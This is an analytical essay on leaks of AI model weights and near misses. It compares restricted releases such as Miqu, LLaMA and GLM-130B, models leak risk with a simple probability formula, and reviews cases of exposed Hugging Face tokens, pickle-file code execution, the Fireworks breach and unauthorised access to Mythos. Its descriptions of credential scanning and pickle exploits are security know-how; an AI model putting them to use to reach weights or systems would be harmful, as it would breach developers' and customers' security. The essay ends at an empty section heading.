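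Users' own tests were harder to fake, but their results conflicted. On EQ-Bench, which tests how well a model understands emotions in dialogue, one user got a score of 83.5 from the four-bit file. That was higher than Mistral Medium and every other model except GPT-4, according to a post in TechBriefly's *Mistral Medium leak unveils Miqu 70b and Mistral 70b* (2024). On MT-Bench, which tests longer conversations, another user placed it just behind Mistral Medium. On a set of German data-protection exams, it answered 17 of 18 questions correctly, while Mixtral, which anyone could download, answered all 18. Few organisations could have trained such a good model by January 2024, so the high scores reduced the number of possible developers, but they could not show that it was Mistral.

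Users also found that Miqu's answers resembled Mistral Medium's, although it did worse on harder problems. An early version of Mistral Medium would behave like that, but so might an imitation. Similar answers can also mislead about whether two models share weights. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) compared how models rated possible next words. They found that Code Llama, which Meta had made by training Llama 2 further, differed more from Llama 2 than did two models that shared no weights with Llama 2.

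Comparing weights is much more reliable. Each layer of a model contains thousands of small processing units, and their order is arbitrary because swapping two of them along with their connections doesn't change the output. If two models are trained from different random starting points, similar units will be in the same positions only by chance, but a model retrained from another keeps its order. Zhu and colleagues' test pairs up the most similar units in two models and checks whether their positions agree. For Miqu and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, the probability of such close agreement by chance was too small for the computer to represent, below about 10 to the power of −307. For Llama 2 and the later Llama 3.1, which Meta trained from scratch, the probability was 0.57.

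This confirms that Miqu came from Llama 2, as Mensch had said a year earlier, but it doesn't show who did the retraining. Outsiders can't use the test to compare Miqu with Mistral Medium because they don't have Mistral Medium's weights. The best evidence for the link to Mistral is still Mensch's word, and he had little reason to claim an embarrassing leak that wasn't Mistral's.

### What Mensch said and what is still unknown

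Mensch blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early access customer. He called Miqu an old model that Mistral had "distributed quite openly". The company had retrained it from Llama 2 as soon as it had its full computing cluster, to start working quickly with "a few selected customers". The main training finished on 27 September 2023, four months before the leak and the same day Mistral released its first language model, Mistral 7B.

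He did not say that Miqu was Mistral Medium, but AI News ran the headline that Miqu was "confirmed to be an early Mistral-medium checkpoint", meaning a copy saved partway through its development. That may be true, but the claim is based on the resemblance between the two models' answers.

Mensch's two descriptions of the release are also hard to reconcile. "A few selected customers" suggests a short list, while "quite openly" could mean that Mistral attached few conditions, that it did not hide the arrangement, or that more people had copies than the first phrase implies. Calling the model widely available also makes the loss sound smaller, which he had a motive to do.

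Mistral has not named the customer or published the contract. It is not known how many customers had copies, whether the employee had permission to open the files, or whether the employee and Miqu Dev were the same person.

Mistral also has not said whether the watermark in the leaked files identified the source. Mensch knew within three days that the files came from a customer's employee. The watermark could have revealed this only if it survived quantisation and each customer's copy carried a different one, as in the scheme that *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) describes. The customer may simply have admitted the leak, or perhaps only one customer had that version.

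### A request for credit

Mensch proposed an edit, titled "Might consider attribution", to the uploader's description of the model. He did not publicly ask for the files to come down. The page's history lists the edit under both his name and miqudev's, which suggests that the uploader accepted it, though news reports treated it as a joke in the comments. The description, *miqu 70b*, now begins with "Leaked from" above a large logo made of block characters.

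Some users were stricter than Mistral. In the discussion *Ethical issue(s)*, one asked for the model to be removed out of respect for the company. Others replied that Mistral didn't seem to care, and that Hugging Face should ask the company before deleting anything. One user promised to upload the files again if they disappeared, and another promised to share them by torrent. All three files were still on Hugging Face a year later.

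People also built new models from Miqu. One of them, wolfram's *miqu-1-103b-GGUF*, stacks overlapping blocks of Miqu's 80 layers (the first 40, the middle 40 and the last 40) to make a larger model with 120. Its maker credits Mistral with the original and recommends the company's newer official models. 152334H later added a licence term that forbade merging the converted copy, but conceded that the term couldn't bind people who had already downloaded it.

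In *Performance*, a discussion of one such merge, makers of these models argue that Mistral held back because nobody can own copyright in model weights, which left it no grounds for a takedown. That is unlikely to be the whole reason, since a company can send a copyright notice without first settling the question in court, and Anlatan and Meta had both done so over leaked weights.

A better explanation is that Mistral had little to lose. It had already released the weights of Mistral 7B and Mixtral, the leaked model was out of date, and Mensch used the same posts to advertise progress on its next model. Miqu also came without a licence, which gave businesses a reason to avoid it. A user on the upload page complained that this made it "proprietary by default" and asked Mensch to release it properly.

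Mistral still lost something, because it was charging for access to Mistral Medium and Miqu offered something similar for free. By 31 January a takedown would have achieved little, so Mensch may have been making the best of a leak he couldn't reverse. Even so, his good humour in public suggests that Mistral would not have paid much to prevent this particular leak. It doesn't show what the company said to the customer in private, or how it would have reacted to losing its newest model.

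### Why Mistral's network could not show the leak

Mistral's systems could record that it had sent a model to a customer, but that transfer was authorised and would have looked the same whether or not a leak followed. The files were then on the customer's machines. When the employee copied them or uploaded them to Hugging Face, the data had no reason to pass through Mistral's network, so even perfect monitoring there would not have detected either step. Meta at least had a download link that a stranger later reused, but there is no record of anything similar for Miqu.

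The customer was better placed to detect the leak. The three files total about 116 gigabytes and would take more than two and a half hours to upload over a 100-megabit connection, which an office that measured outgoing traffic could notice. Traffic monitoring would have missed an employee who carried the files home on a portable drive, and nobody has said which happened. Hugging Face could see the upload itself, but large files from unfamiliar accounts are normal there.

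Mistral could have asked to monitor its customers' machines, but many customers want their own copy of a model so that they don't have to send medical records or other sensitive data to an outside company. Monitoring would undo part of that benefit. Another option is to supply the model on dedicated hardware, but *TRAP* (2024) points out that someone could still try to extract it.

### Copies held by customers as a warning sign

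Mistral knew before the leak that copies existed outside the company, and could have limited their number. That answers the first three of the four questions about a warning sign. But this sign doesn't distinguish leaks from safe releases, because every customer for this kind of product holds a copy. Willison noted in *Medium is the new large* that in 2025 Mistral was still offering a closed model, Mistral Medium 3, that customers could run on their own machines with as few as four graphics processors.

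The number of people who can open the files is a better guide to the risk of a leak than the number of customers. In Nevo's calculation, if each person has a 0.1 per cent chance of leaking the model, the risk is about 0.5 per cent for five customers with one employee each, and almost 10 per cent if each customer has twenty employees with access.

Mistral may never have known how many people at the customer had access. The customer controls who can open a shared folder, and can add people without telling anyone. A developer can fix this by requiring a list of named staff in the contract and setting a maximum, say five. Both sides could then see this warning sign before any leak. It is impossible to say whether the number would distinguish Miqu from safer releases, because nobody has published how many people had access at this customer or any other.

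Old copies are easier to track. A developer can record when it sends each copy and ask the customer to delete it within, say, 30 days of receiving a replacement. Any copy still unaccounted for after that would be overdue. Miqu's training had finished four months earlier, and Mensch called it old, but it isn't known whether this customer had moved to a newer model or whether Mistral had asked for the old one back. Deletion is also hard to verify, and it would have come too late if the employee had already made a private copy. Overdue copies are probably common among customers who never leak anything, but a deletion request takes one email, so false alarms would take little effort to handle.

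Another possible warning sign is a contract that doesn't require customers to report unauthorised copying. The developer can check whether the clause is there before it sends the files. Mistral's contract is private, though, and may well have included one. Such a clause helps only if the customer notices the copying and is willing to admit it, perhaps at the risk of losing access to the model. Its main value is that the developer might learn of copying it can't detect itself. A prompt report could have given Mistral time to intervene if the employee took the files weeks before uploading them, but if the employee uploaded them straight from work, the 4chan link would probably have appeared before any report.

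Mistral could have taken all these precautions and still accepted the customer, by asking for a list of names, a deletion date and a promise to report problems. But in the autumn of 2023 Mistral was less than a year old and in a hurry to work with its first customers, so even these small demands may not have seemed worth making to protect a model it expected to replace.

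## Restricted releases that leaked and those that did not

LLaMA and Miqu leaked after their developers had given copies to outsiders. The number of recipients would be a useful warning sign only if restricted releases that stayed secure had fewer of them. Four more releases allow a rough comparison. Stable Diffusion in August 2022 and Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024 leaked shortly before their developers published them. Meta's OPT-175B and Tsinghua University's GLM-130B, both from 2022, have no confirmed leak.

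A developer can also restrict a model by keeping the weights on its own servers and choosing who may use it there. Outsiders may still gain access to the model without obtaining the weights. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, outsiders reportedly guessed the location of a model that Anthropic had billed as too dangerous to release, and gained access to it. There is no report that they copied its weights, so Mythos doesn't belong in the comparison.

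### Stable Diffusion and Llama 3.1: leaks before a planned release

On 10 August 2022 Stability AI announced that it would give Stable Diffusion to about 1,000 researchers, according to the French news site ActuIA. Researchers had to request the files, which the team said was meant to prevent misuse, 80 Level reported. But Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* already promised a public release "soon", and the company published the weights on 22 August. By then they had leaked, and 4chan users were using them to make nude pictures of celebrities.

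The exact date of the leak is uncertain. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 314* dates the celebrity pictures to 17 August. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) puts the leak 12 days after Stability first let people use the model on its servers. Both can be right if that testing began around 5 August. Testing had certainly begun by the research release, because Stability was already reporting more than 10,000 testers, who made 1.7 million images a day. Researchers had therefore probably had the files for about a week before the leak.

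Stable Diffusion was also easy to run. The two-gigabyte model needed only 6.9 gigabytes of memory on an ordinary graphics card.

Llama 3.1 405B leaked even though it was about 400 times larger. A download link appeared on 4chan the day before Meta published the model on 23 July 2024. Reports give different sizes for the files, probably because they use different units. Wallstreetcn's *Meta's Llama-3.1-405B leaked, available for download, outperforming GPT-4o!* (2024) gives 763.84 gigabytes, while GenAI360's *A Small Language Model Week, GPT-4 Mini, Llama-3 405B Leaked* gives almost 820. Many programs count a gigabyte as 1,073,741,824 bytes instead of a billion, and 763.84 of these larger gigabytes equal about 820 ordinary ones. That size also fits the model, since 405 billion numbers at two bytes each take up 810 gigabytes.

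Wallstreetcn reported download speeds of around 14 megabytes a second. At that rate the files would have taken about 16 hours, so even someone who started immediately would have been only hours ahead of people who waited for Meta.

It is unclear who put the model online. NewBeeNLP's *What the Leaked Llama 3.1 405B Reveals About Meta's Newest LLM* describes a Hugging Face page that disappeared, apparently because its owner had not made it private in time. Some users traced the leak to a GitHub page belonging to Microsoft's Azure cloud service. This was a leak by a recipient if a partner preparing for the launch made the mistake, but Meta may instead have published its own files too early. The Wallstreetcn article also raises the possibility that Meta leaked the model on purpose, but its only evidence is that LLaMA had leaked the year before.

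A dispute over a later version of Stable Diffusion shows that it can be hard to define a leak. When the company Runway posted version 1.5 on Hugging Face, Stability called it a leak and asked for its removal, then withdrew the request. In the discussion *Legal issue(s)*, one user called the upload a "pirated copy", while another pointed out that Runway had worked on the model with Stability. The comparison also leaves out this case because Runway was a co-developer, not an outside recipient.

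### OPT-175B and GLM-130B: no confirmed leak

Meta announced OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion parameters, in *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022), nearly ten months before LLaMA. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reports that the model roughly matched OpenAI's GPT-3. Meta offered it for non-commercial research to academics, people in government and civil society, and industrial laboratories, and later released LLaMA on almost the same terms.

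Meta has described its vetting for OPT-175B in more detail than for LLaMA. For OPT-175B, it gave priority to applicants who linked to earlier publications, wrote from an institutional email address and explained their research plans at length. Staff checked each request by hand before sending a download link, and the company opened access gradually. It doesn't appear to have published how many people it approved.

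People also had less reason to leak OPT-175B. Meta published the smaller OPT models openly, including one with 66 billion parameters, so anyone could download a large model from the same family. The full model takes up 350 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, too much for four 80-gigabyte data-centre cards. Zhang and colleagues also warned that it often repeated itself and handled direct instructions badly.

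*OPT 175B NumPy*, a page on Hugging Face, raises doubts about whether OPT-175B stayed among approved researchers. It describes how its creator converted the weights to another format at home, using about 600 gigabytes of hard-disk space in place of memory, and recommends a program for running the result. If the page offered the complete weights without Meta's permission, OPT-175B leaked and hardly anyone noticed, but neither condition is established.

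GLM-130B is a Chinese and English model from Tsinghua and the company Zhipu.AI. Dong (2023), in *The GLM LLMs*, reports that about 1,000 organisations in 70 countries requested it between August 2022 and March 2023, but doesn't say how many requests the team approved. The files took up as much as 260 gigabytes, in 60 pieces, according to the project's GitHub page, zai-org's *GLM-130B*. Within weeks the team published a way to quantise the model to four bits so it could run on four 24-gigabyte gaming cards with almost no loss of quality.

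GLM-130B may not have been a restricted release. *GLM-130B* (2022) calls the weights "publicly accessible", but *The GLM-130B License* (GLM-130B Model Team) allows only non-commercial research and doesn't let recipients transfer the licence. It also requires a copyright notice in "all copies", which suggests that some recipients might make copies. If almost any researcher could get the files by asking, nobody had much reason to leak them, and a researcher who gave them to a colleague might not have thought of it as a leak.

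### What separates the two groups

The sizes below assume two bytes per number.

| Release | Recipients | Size | Hardware needed | Evidence of demand | Open release announced | Known leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | about 1,000 researchers | 2 GB | one gaming card | over 10,000 testers | yes, "soon" | yes |
| LLaMA | 4,000 researchers by December 2023 | 13.5 to 130 GB | one gaming card for the smallest version, quantised | over 100,000 requests by July 2023 | no | yes |
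| Miqu | "a few" customers | 140 GB | about two gaming cards at four bits | similar to a paid model | no | yes |
| Llama 3.1 405B | unknown | 820 GB | one data-centre server at eight bits | months of anticipation | yes, for the next day | yes |
| OPT-175B | unknown | 350 GB | at least five 80 GB data-centre cards | unknown | no | none confirmed |
| GLM-130B | unknown; about 1,000 organisations applied | 260 GB | four gaming cards at four bits | the same 1,000 applications | no | none confirmed |

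The largest model leaked, so file size does not separate the models that leaked from those that did not. Hardware requirements are a slightly better guide. Stable Diffusion and the smallest LLaMA could run on one gaming card, and both leaked. But Llama 3.1 405B also leaked, and Willison noted in *Introducing Llama 3.1* that it needed a server even after Meta had halved the precision of its numbers.

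An approaching release date may weaken people's reasons for keeping a model private. Someone who leaks a model the day before its release does little damage and probably expects little punishment. Stable Diffusion and Llama 3.1 fit this explanation, and neither OPT-175B nor GLM-130B had an announced date for unrestricted release. It is less clear whether LLaMA fits. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that Meta had planned to open-source it anyway, but applicants had no release date to wait for.

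The number of recipients is the least informative factor, because it is missing for three of the six releases. The evidence from the others is mixed. Miqu leaked although only a few customers had it, while GLM-130B may have gone to hundreds of organisations without a known leak.

OPT-175B and LLaMA are the closest comparison because Meta offered both to the same kinds of people under non-commercial terms. But LLaMA was smaller, and it came out three months after ChatGPT, which had made language models famous. Meta had also published other OPT models openly, while all the LLaMA models were restricted, and it may have checked OPT applicants more carefully. Any of these differences could explain why only LLaMA is known to have leaked, but two releases are too few to tell which one mattered.

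### Whether Meta had a precedent

Much of the criticism of Meta came after the LLaMA leak, so it may reflect hindsight bias. But on 5 February 2023, nineteen days before Meta announced LLaMA, Solaiman, a researcher at Hugging Face, posted a paper that cited the Stable Diffusion leak as a reason to guard against leaks in staged releases.

Solaiman also explained that approving each recipient would not be enough, because researchers share things within their own circles and a developer can't fully monitor whether they pass the weights on. Solaiman therefore considered restricting downloads "unreliable as a technical mechanism", but still worth doing because it creates some barrier to sharing. The paper described how LLaMA would leak a month later, though it did not mention LLaMA or estimate the chance of a leak.

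Meta's own OPT-175B was a more reassuring precedent. Approved researchers had had access to it for more than nine months without a publicised leak, and Meta said it had shared LLaMA in the same way as its earlier models. Vice called LLaMA the first proprietary model from a major technology company to leak to the public. An executive could have dismissed the Stable Diffusion leak as a problem for a start-up that was about to publish its weights anyway.

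In February 2023 Meta knew, or could easily have found out, that one recent restricted release had leaked and another apparently had not. LLaMA's smaller versions were closer to the leaked model, Stable Diffusion, in how easily people could run them. Meta could not have predicted a leak with confidence from this evidence, but it had enough reason to plan for one.

### How the risk grows with the number of recipients

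Nevo's calculation for fifty people works for any number. If n recipients act independently and each has the same chance p of leaking the weights, the chance that all of them keep the weights private is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one leak is therefore:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

For Nevo's 50 people, with a 2 per cent chance each, P is about 64 per cent. For 1,000 recipients with a 0.1 per cent chance each, P is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 per cent. The results are nearly the same because the expected number of leakers is 1 in both groups (50 × 0.02 and 1,000 × 0.001). When p is small, this number largely determines the risk, so a developer who cuts each recipient's chance of leaking to a tenth can have about ten times as many recipients at the same risk.

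A developer could use the formula to limit the number of recipients before a release. If the developer accepts a 10 per cent chance of a leak, it can have five recipients when p is 2 per cent, 105 when p is 0.1 per cent, and 1,053 when p is 0.01 per cent. But nobody has measured p, so the developer could use the formula to justify almost any limit.

Nevo's 2 per cent also applied to a different group, employees with access to weights worth hundreds of millions of dollars, whom someone might bribe, extort or win over to a cause. He considered LLaMA and Miqu loosely held, and Rodriguez suggested that the people who leaked them had not expected serious repercussions. Bribery is less of a concern with a researcher who received a model for free, but the researcher also has less reason to fear punishment. An estimate of the chance of a leak must also specify a period of time, since a recipient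 who keeps a copy for two years has more opportunities to leak it than one who deletes it after a month.

The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because all the recipients of a model hear the same news about it. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all models excite nobody and are never leaked, while each recipient of the other half has a 0.2 per cent chance of leaking. The average is still 0.1 per cent, but the chance of a leak among 1,000 recipients falls from 63 to about 43 per cent, because the potential leakers are concentrated in half of the releases. A developer that knows its model is exciting should expect a risk of about 86 per cent.

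Private sharing raises the risk of a leak. If each of 1,000 approved researchers gives a copy to two colleagues, 3,000 people hold the weights, though the developer's list still has only 1,000 names. If each holder has a 0.1 per cent chance of leaking them, the chance of a public leak rises to 95 per cent.

The formula also shows how much luck could be involved. Suppose that Stable Diffusion and GLM-130B each had 1,000 recipients, and that each recipient had a 0.1 per cent chance of leaking the model. Each model would then have a 63 per cent chance of leaking, so it would be unremarkable for one to leak and the other not to, even though the risks were identical.

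### How little six releases can prove

Four of the six releases leaked (67 per cent), but the true rate could be very different. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 22 to 96 per cent. At a true rate of 22 per cent, a random sample of six releases would include four or more leaks about once in 40 tries, and at 96 per cent it would include four or fewer about as rarely.

Reclassifying a single release changes the range. Excluding Llama 3.1, because Meta may have published it by mistake, leaves three leaks in five releases and a range of 15 to 95 per cent. If OPT-175B did leak, the count is five in six and the range is 36 to over 99 per cent.

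Even these wide ranges are valid only if the six are a random sample, and they are not, because leaks are more likely to make the news than cases in which researchers kept a model private. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* mentions hundreds of models that developers have released in various ways since OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019. If 50 of them were restricted releases and only these four leaked, the rate would be 8 per cent, well below the bottom of the range.

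The incentives to leak models have also changed since 2024. DeepSeek made R1's weights available for anyone to download in January 2025, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the model as comparable to OpenAI's o1 on several benchmarks. OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models that August. When good models are free, people have less reason to leak an average one, though they may still want the best.

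### Counting false alarms

A developer might have treated a release as at risk if it had at least 1,000 recipients and at least 1,000 people or organisations had applied for the model or tested it. This rule flags Stable Diffusion. It also flags LLaMA if Meta had approved 1,000 people by the time of the leak, and GLM-130B if its team approved nearly every applicant. It misses Miqu, and nobody can apply it to Llama 3.1 or OPT-175B without knowing how many recipients they had.

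On those generous assumptions, the rule flags three releases and is right about two of them, but wrong about GLM-130B. Flagging all six releases would have been right four times, the same proportion. The rule therefore adds nothing to the assumption that every restricted release is likely to leak.

Raising the demand threshold to 10,000 would remove the false alarm and keep both correct alarms. But the only reason to choose 10,000 is that it fits these cases, and using it means comparing individual testers with whole organisations.

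Other signs look better, but could easily do so by chance. Only Stable Diffusion and LLaMA could run on a single gaming graphics card, and both leaked, so using this as a warning sign would have raised no false alarms. But four of the six releases leaked, so a meaningless sign present in two releases would have a 40 per cent chance of looking just as good (both releases leaked in 6 of the 15 possible pairs). Even a meaningless sign present in four releases would have a 1 in 15 chance of matching the four leaks exactly, and anyone who tries enough signs will probably find one that seems to work.

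Undetected leaks could also change the rule's record. If someone copied GLM-130B and kept the copy private, the rule's only false alarm was a correct warning. The effects of acting on that warning are easier to judge. Cancelling the release would have denied GLM-130B to researchers at about 1,000 organisations, whereas approving them in small groups, as Meta did with OPT-175B, would only have delayed access for some.

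## Exposures and intrusions in which weights are not known to have escaped

Six restricted releases are too few to show which warning signs matter, but there are far more near misses. A near miss is an exposure or intrusion that could have led to a weight leak but, as far as the public knows, did not. An exposure is a way in that someone has left open, such as a password in public code, while an intrusion is when an outsider gets in. A developer can learn its weak points from either before it has lost anything.

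Each near miss is weaker evidence than a leak, however. Many would never have led to a leak, because nobody found the way in or there was nothing valuable to take. A few may have been leaks that nobody noticed. Security companies also find and publicise many near misses, and they have a reason to stress the worst that could have happened because they sell protection.

### Access tokens in public code

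*+1500 HuggingFace API Tokens were exposed* (Lanyado, 2023) describes how the security company Lasso searched GitHub and Hugging Face in November 2023 for access tokens that programmers had left in public files. Because Hugging Face's tokens follow a fixed pattern, the team could search for that pattern. GitHub displayed only 100 of about 2,400 matches, so the team split the search into many narrower ones. It then used a Hugging Face service to check whether each token still worked, who owned it and what it allowed.

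The team found 1,681 working tokens, which gave access to the accounts of 723 organisations, including Meta, Microsoft and Google. Of these, 655 could be used to change files as well as read them, including 77 that worked on organisations' files. As a demonstration, the team created a page for a model called "test" in Meta's Llama account. By the team's count, the tokens gave access to more than 10,000 private models.

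That figure measures what a thief could have reached. A private model on Hugging Face might be a company's main product or an abandoned experiment, and Lanyado gives no estimate of how many were valuable. Lasso's team did download one of Microsoft's private models, using an older kind of token that Hugging Face had supposedly retired. Strictly, this was a leak, since Microsoft had not agreed to the download, but Lasso reported the problem and Hugging Face fixed it. Meta, Google, Microsoft and many others revoked their exposed tokens on the day they heard from Lasso.

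Two years later another security company, Wiz, examined the private AI companies on Forbes magazine's AI 50 list. SecureWorld's *Two-Thirds of Leading AI Companies Leaking Secrets on GitHub, Report Finds* (2025) covered the results that November. Wiz searched places that ordinary scans miss, including old versions of files, deleted copies of projects and employees' personal accounts. When a programmer removes a key from a file, it usually remains in the old versions.

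According to Wiz's *Exposure Report*, 65 per cent of the companies with a presence on GitHub had exposed at least one secret that Wiz could verify. One of them had no public repositories and only 14 members on GitHub. Wiz found no exposed secrets at another company, which had 60 public repositories and 28 members. Wiz took this as a sign that good habits can prevent exposures, which is plausible, but a single company is weak evidence.

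Few of Wiz's examples involve model weights. A key belonging to the software company LangChain, for instance, revealed who worked there. The important exception was a token in a deleted copy of a project that gave access to about 1,000 private models at a company Wiz did not name. Keys belonging to that company's employees also exposed the training data for many of its models.

Nearly half of Wiz's warnings either failed to reach the affected company or got no reply. Tenable (2025), also a security company, had the same trouble reporting a powerful Hugging Face token in a public project. It asked for a security contact on 14 April and again on 2 May. When no one answered, it proposed a change to the project's code, hoping the maintainers would notice.

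Some exposed keys let a stranger use a model without copying it. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported that an employee of Elon Musk's company xAI had left a key on GitHub for two months. Anyone who found it could have queried private models that xAI had apparently made for internal data from SpaceX, Tesla and Twitter. Nothing indicates that the key also gave access to the weight files.

### Private models on other companies' machines

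A developer that protects its own tokens can still lose a model through the company that stores or runs it. In research published in April 2024, Wiz tested whether one Hugging Face customer could access another's models. Pickle, a common format for storing weights, can hold commands as well as numbers, and a computer may run those commands when it loads the file. The researchers added commands to a copy of GPT-2, an old OpenAI model, uploaded it and asked Hugging Face to run it.

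The Wiz researchers' commands ran on a Hugging Face system that also served other customers. Wiz says the researchers found credentials there that would have let them move further into the system. The Information reported that they could have read and edited other customers' private models. Hugging Face worked with Wiz to fix the problem.

Hugging Face already had a warning sign from its scans of pickle files. It labelled the files it considered dangerous but still ran them because so many users depended on the format. It could have counted how many labelled files it ran on shared machines and set a limit of zero. Most of those files were probably harmless, so refusing them all would have inconvenienced many honest users, but Hugging Face could have avoided this by running them on separate machines.

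The closest recent case to a weight leak was at Fireworks AI, which runs and trains models for more than 10,000 customers. On 6 October 2026 it discovered that someone was using its internal credentials without permission. According to *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026), Fireworks reported in its first notice no sign that the intruder had reached customers' models or datasets. On 24 October intruders reached its development machines through an outside cloud provider.

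Fireworks revised its account on 9 November, nearly five weeks after the first discovery. It now said the early October breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026).

It is hard to tell how serious this was. In *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, 杨 (2026) takes "incomplete models" to mean the weights of unfinished models. A model saved late in its training may work nearly as well as the final version, so a copy could be valuable. If the phrase instead means that the intruders reached only some of a model's files, they may have got nothing they could run. It is also unclear whether they copied the weights or only had access to them.

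The attackers who breached Fireworks may not have wanted the weights. Fireworks linked the attack to "LLMjacking", in which criminals steal credentials, run models at the victim's expense and resell the access. In some cases, Google's investigators saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a day (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*). Such a thief has little use for a file of weights, which would need expensive hardware to run. Many break-ins at AI companies may therefore be weak evidence of how often people try to steal weights, although an intruder looking for credentials can still come across a model.

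The breach also spread to Fireworks' customers. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) reports Uber's statement that an attacker used Fireworks' valid credentials to read drivers' licence data in a cloud environment Uber had built for Fireworks, and that Uber's alerts never went off. Cursor, a coding company, said that a key it had issued to Fireworks gave access to a store of records from its coding agents. Permitted access looks normal until someone misuses it, a difficulty Mistral also faced with Miqu.

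### Claude Mythos Preview: use without possession

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it offered only to selected companies because the model was skilled at cyberattacks. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day of the announcement. They could send it requests and read its answers, but nobody has reported that they had its weights.

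Anthropic confirmed only part of this. It said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through "one of our third-party vendor environments". The Next Web reported that Anthropic had no evidence the access had gone beyond that environment or affected its core systems.

Fortune (2026) summarises the rest of the account, which depends on Bloomberg's unnamed source and the material Bloomberg saw. One member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor and had some access through that job. The group guessed where the model was from information about Anthropic's past practices, which hackers had obtained earlier from Mercor, an AI training company. The group was still using the model when Bloomberg published the story. According to Doyle (2026), in *Rogue users allegedly access Anthropic's restricted Claude Mythos model*, the members belonged to a group on the chat service Discord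 that looks for information about unreleased models.

SiliconANGLE (2026) noted that Bloomberg also had screenshots and a live demonstration. These are good evidence that the group could use the model, but much weaker evidence of how the group got in. They are also weak support for the source's claim that nobody had used the model for cyberattacks, since someone close to the group would have a strong motive to say so.

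If the account is right, Anthropic had at least two warning signs. The first was the theft from Mercor, which had given outsiders clues about where Anthropic put its models. Anthropic could have adopted a rule of changing its addresses after any such theft, but it is not clear whether it knew before April what the stolen material revealed. The second was the group's attempts to guess an address. Wrong guesses normally produce failed requests, which a server can count, and Doyle writes that the group had apparently made many attempts. But automated programs probe internet servers all day, so a low threshold for failed requests would produce constant false alarms.

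IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026) describes the group's techniques as ordinary and well known. Guessing an address isn't enough if the server refuses the visitor, and the contractor's access seems to have gotten the group in. Before announcing the model, Anthropic could have counted the people at outside companies who had access to it and kept that number small.

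The contractor's access would have been far more dangerous if it had included the stored weights. There is no evidence that it did, and a contractor can use a model without permission to read its files. Anthropic could still cut off the group's access.

### Mistral's stolen code, May 2026

Two years after the Miqu leak, Mistral was one of many victims of a different kind of theft. On 11 May 2026, criminals began hiding malicious code in free software packages that programmers use, starting with a collection called TanStack. The code stole passwords and keys from the programmers' machines. SafeDep's *Mass Supply Chain Attack Hits TanStack, Mistral AI npm and PyPI Packages* counts more than 170 affected packages on one service alone.

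A criminal group called TeamPCP then offered about 450 of Mistral's code repositories for sale at $25,000, according to TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online*. The group said it had roughly five gigabytes of code for training, testing and running models, and threatened to publish it all if nobody bought it within a week.

Mistral's accounts of the incident differ in emphasis. Its advisory, *TanStack supply chain attack affecting Mistral SDK packages* (2026), reported that the attack involved one developer's device and had no impact on the company's "global infrastructure". The advisory did not mention stolen repositories. But Mistral told the news site BleepingComputer that the criminals had compromised a code management system. It added that the affected data was not part of its core repositories and that its hosted services, user data, and research and testing environments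 were untouched.

These statements are compatible if the thieves used one developer's login to copy less important code. Nobody outside Mistral could check at the time whether this had happened. Hackread's *TeamPCP Claims Sale of Mistral AI Repositories Amid Mini Shai-Hulud Attack* noted that there was no public evidence that the repositories on offer were genuine.

The haul was probably too small to include a major model. Five gigabytes spread over 450 repositories is about 11 megabytes each, which is reasonable for code. At two bytes per number, five gigabytes can hold 2.5 billion numbers, while even Mistral's first language model had about 7 billion. A four-bit copy of that model would take up only about 3.5 gigabytes, so the size alone doesn't rule out a small model. But Mistral had already released that model for free, and a seller with the weights of a better one would surely have advertised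 them.

If the repositories contained the addresses of stored models and working keys to them, a buyer of the code could still have copied the weights, as an intruder may have done at NovelAI. Mistral has not made clear publicly whether the code contained such keys. The same attack affected two employees at OpenAI, where, according to The Hacker News, the intruders took only "limited credential material" from the code repositories those employees could open. Even a few stolen credentials can be more dangerous than a large amount of stolen code if the company doesn't replace them quickly.

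Mistral closed its investigation on 14 May, three days after the attack began. One infected device is simpler to examine than a whole cloud service, so three days may have been enough. But Fireworks also reported no sign of access to customers' models at first, then corrected this a month later. So an early statement that nothing else was affected is only modest evidence that the weights are safe.

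### Signs that recur

Exposed credentials are the most common weakness in these cases, but no public evidence shows that they caused any of the three leaks. A stolen credential is a plausible explanation only for the NovelAI leak.

Access by people at other companies is more closely connected to an actual leak. A customer's employee released Miqu, a contractor's access reportedly let outsiders use Mythos, and Uber's data was exposed through its supplier. In each case, a company trusted an organisation whose staff and security it did not control. As with Miqu, the number of outside people with access would be a better indicator than the number of outside companies.

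Both LLaMA and Mythos attracted people who enjoyed getting hold of models they were not supposed to have. Their interest is visible in advance to someone who reads the right forums, but it is hard to use as an indicator because any famous unreleased model will have people looking for it. A forum user's boast that includes answers from a restricted model is more useful, because it shows the developer that some control has failed, possibly before anyone has reached the weights. None of the three leaks is known to have followed this pattern, so it is only a possible leading indicator.

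Slow responses recur mainly among the near misses. xAI's key stayed public for two months, and many companies never answered Wiz. In July 2026 an intruder reached a limited set of Hugging Face's internal datasets and several credentials its services used, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company later changed its alerting so that serious alerts reach staff within minutes on any day of the week.

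A fast response would have helped less with LLaMA and Miqu. LLaMA was already public when Meta closed the reused download link, and Mistral never had an alert to respond to. Speed helps only if there is something to detect before the weights leave, and that is more likely with a stolen key than with a dishonest recipient.

### How common the signs are

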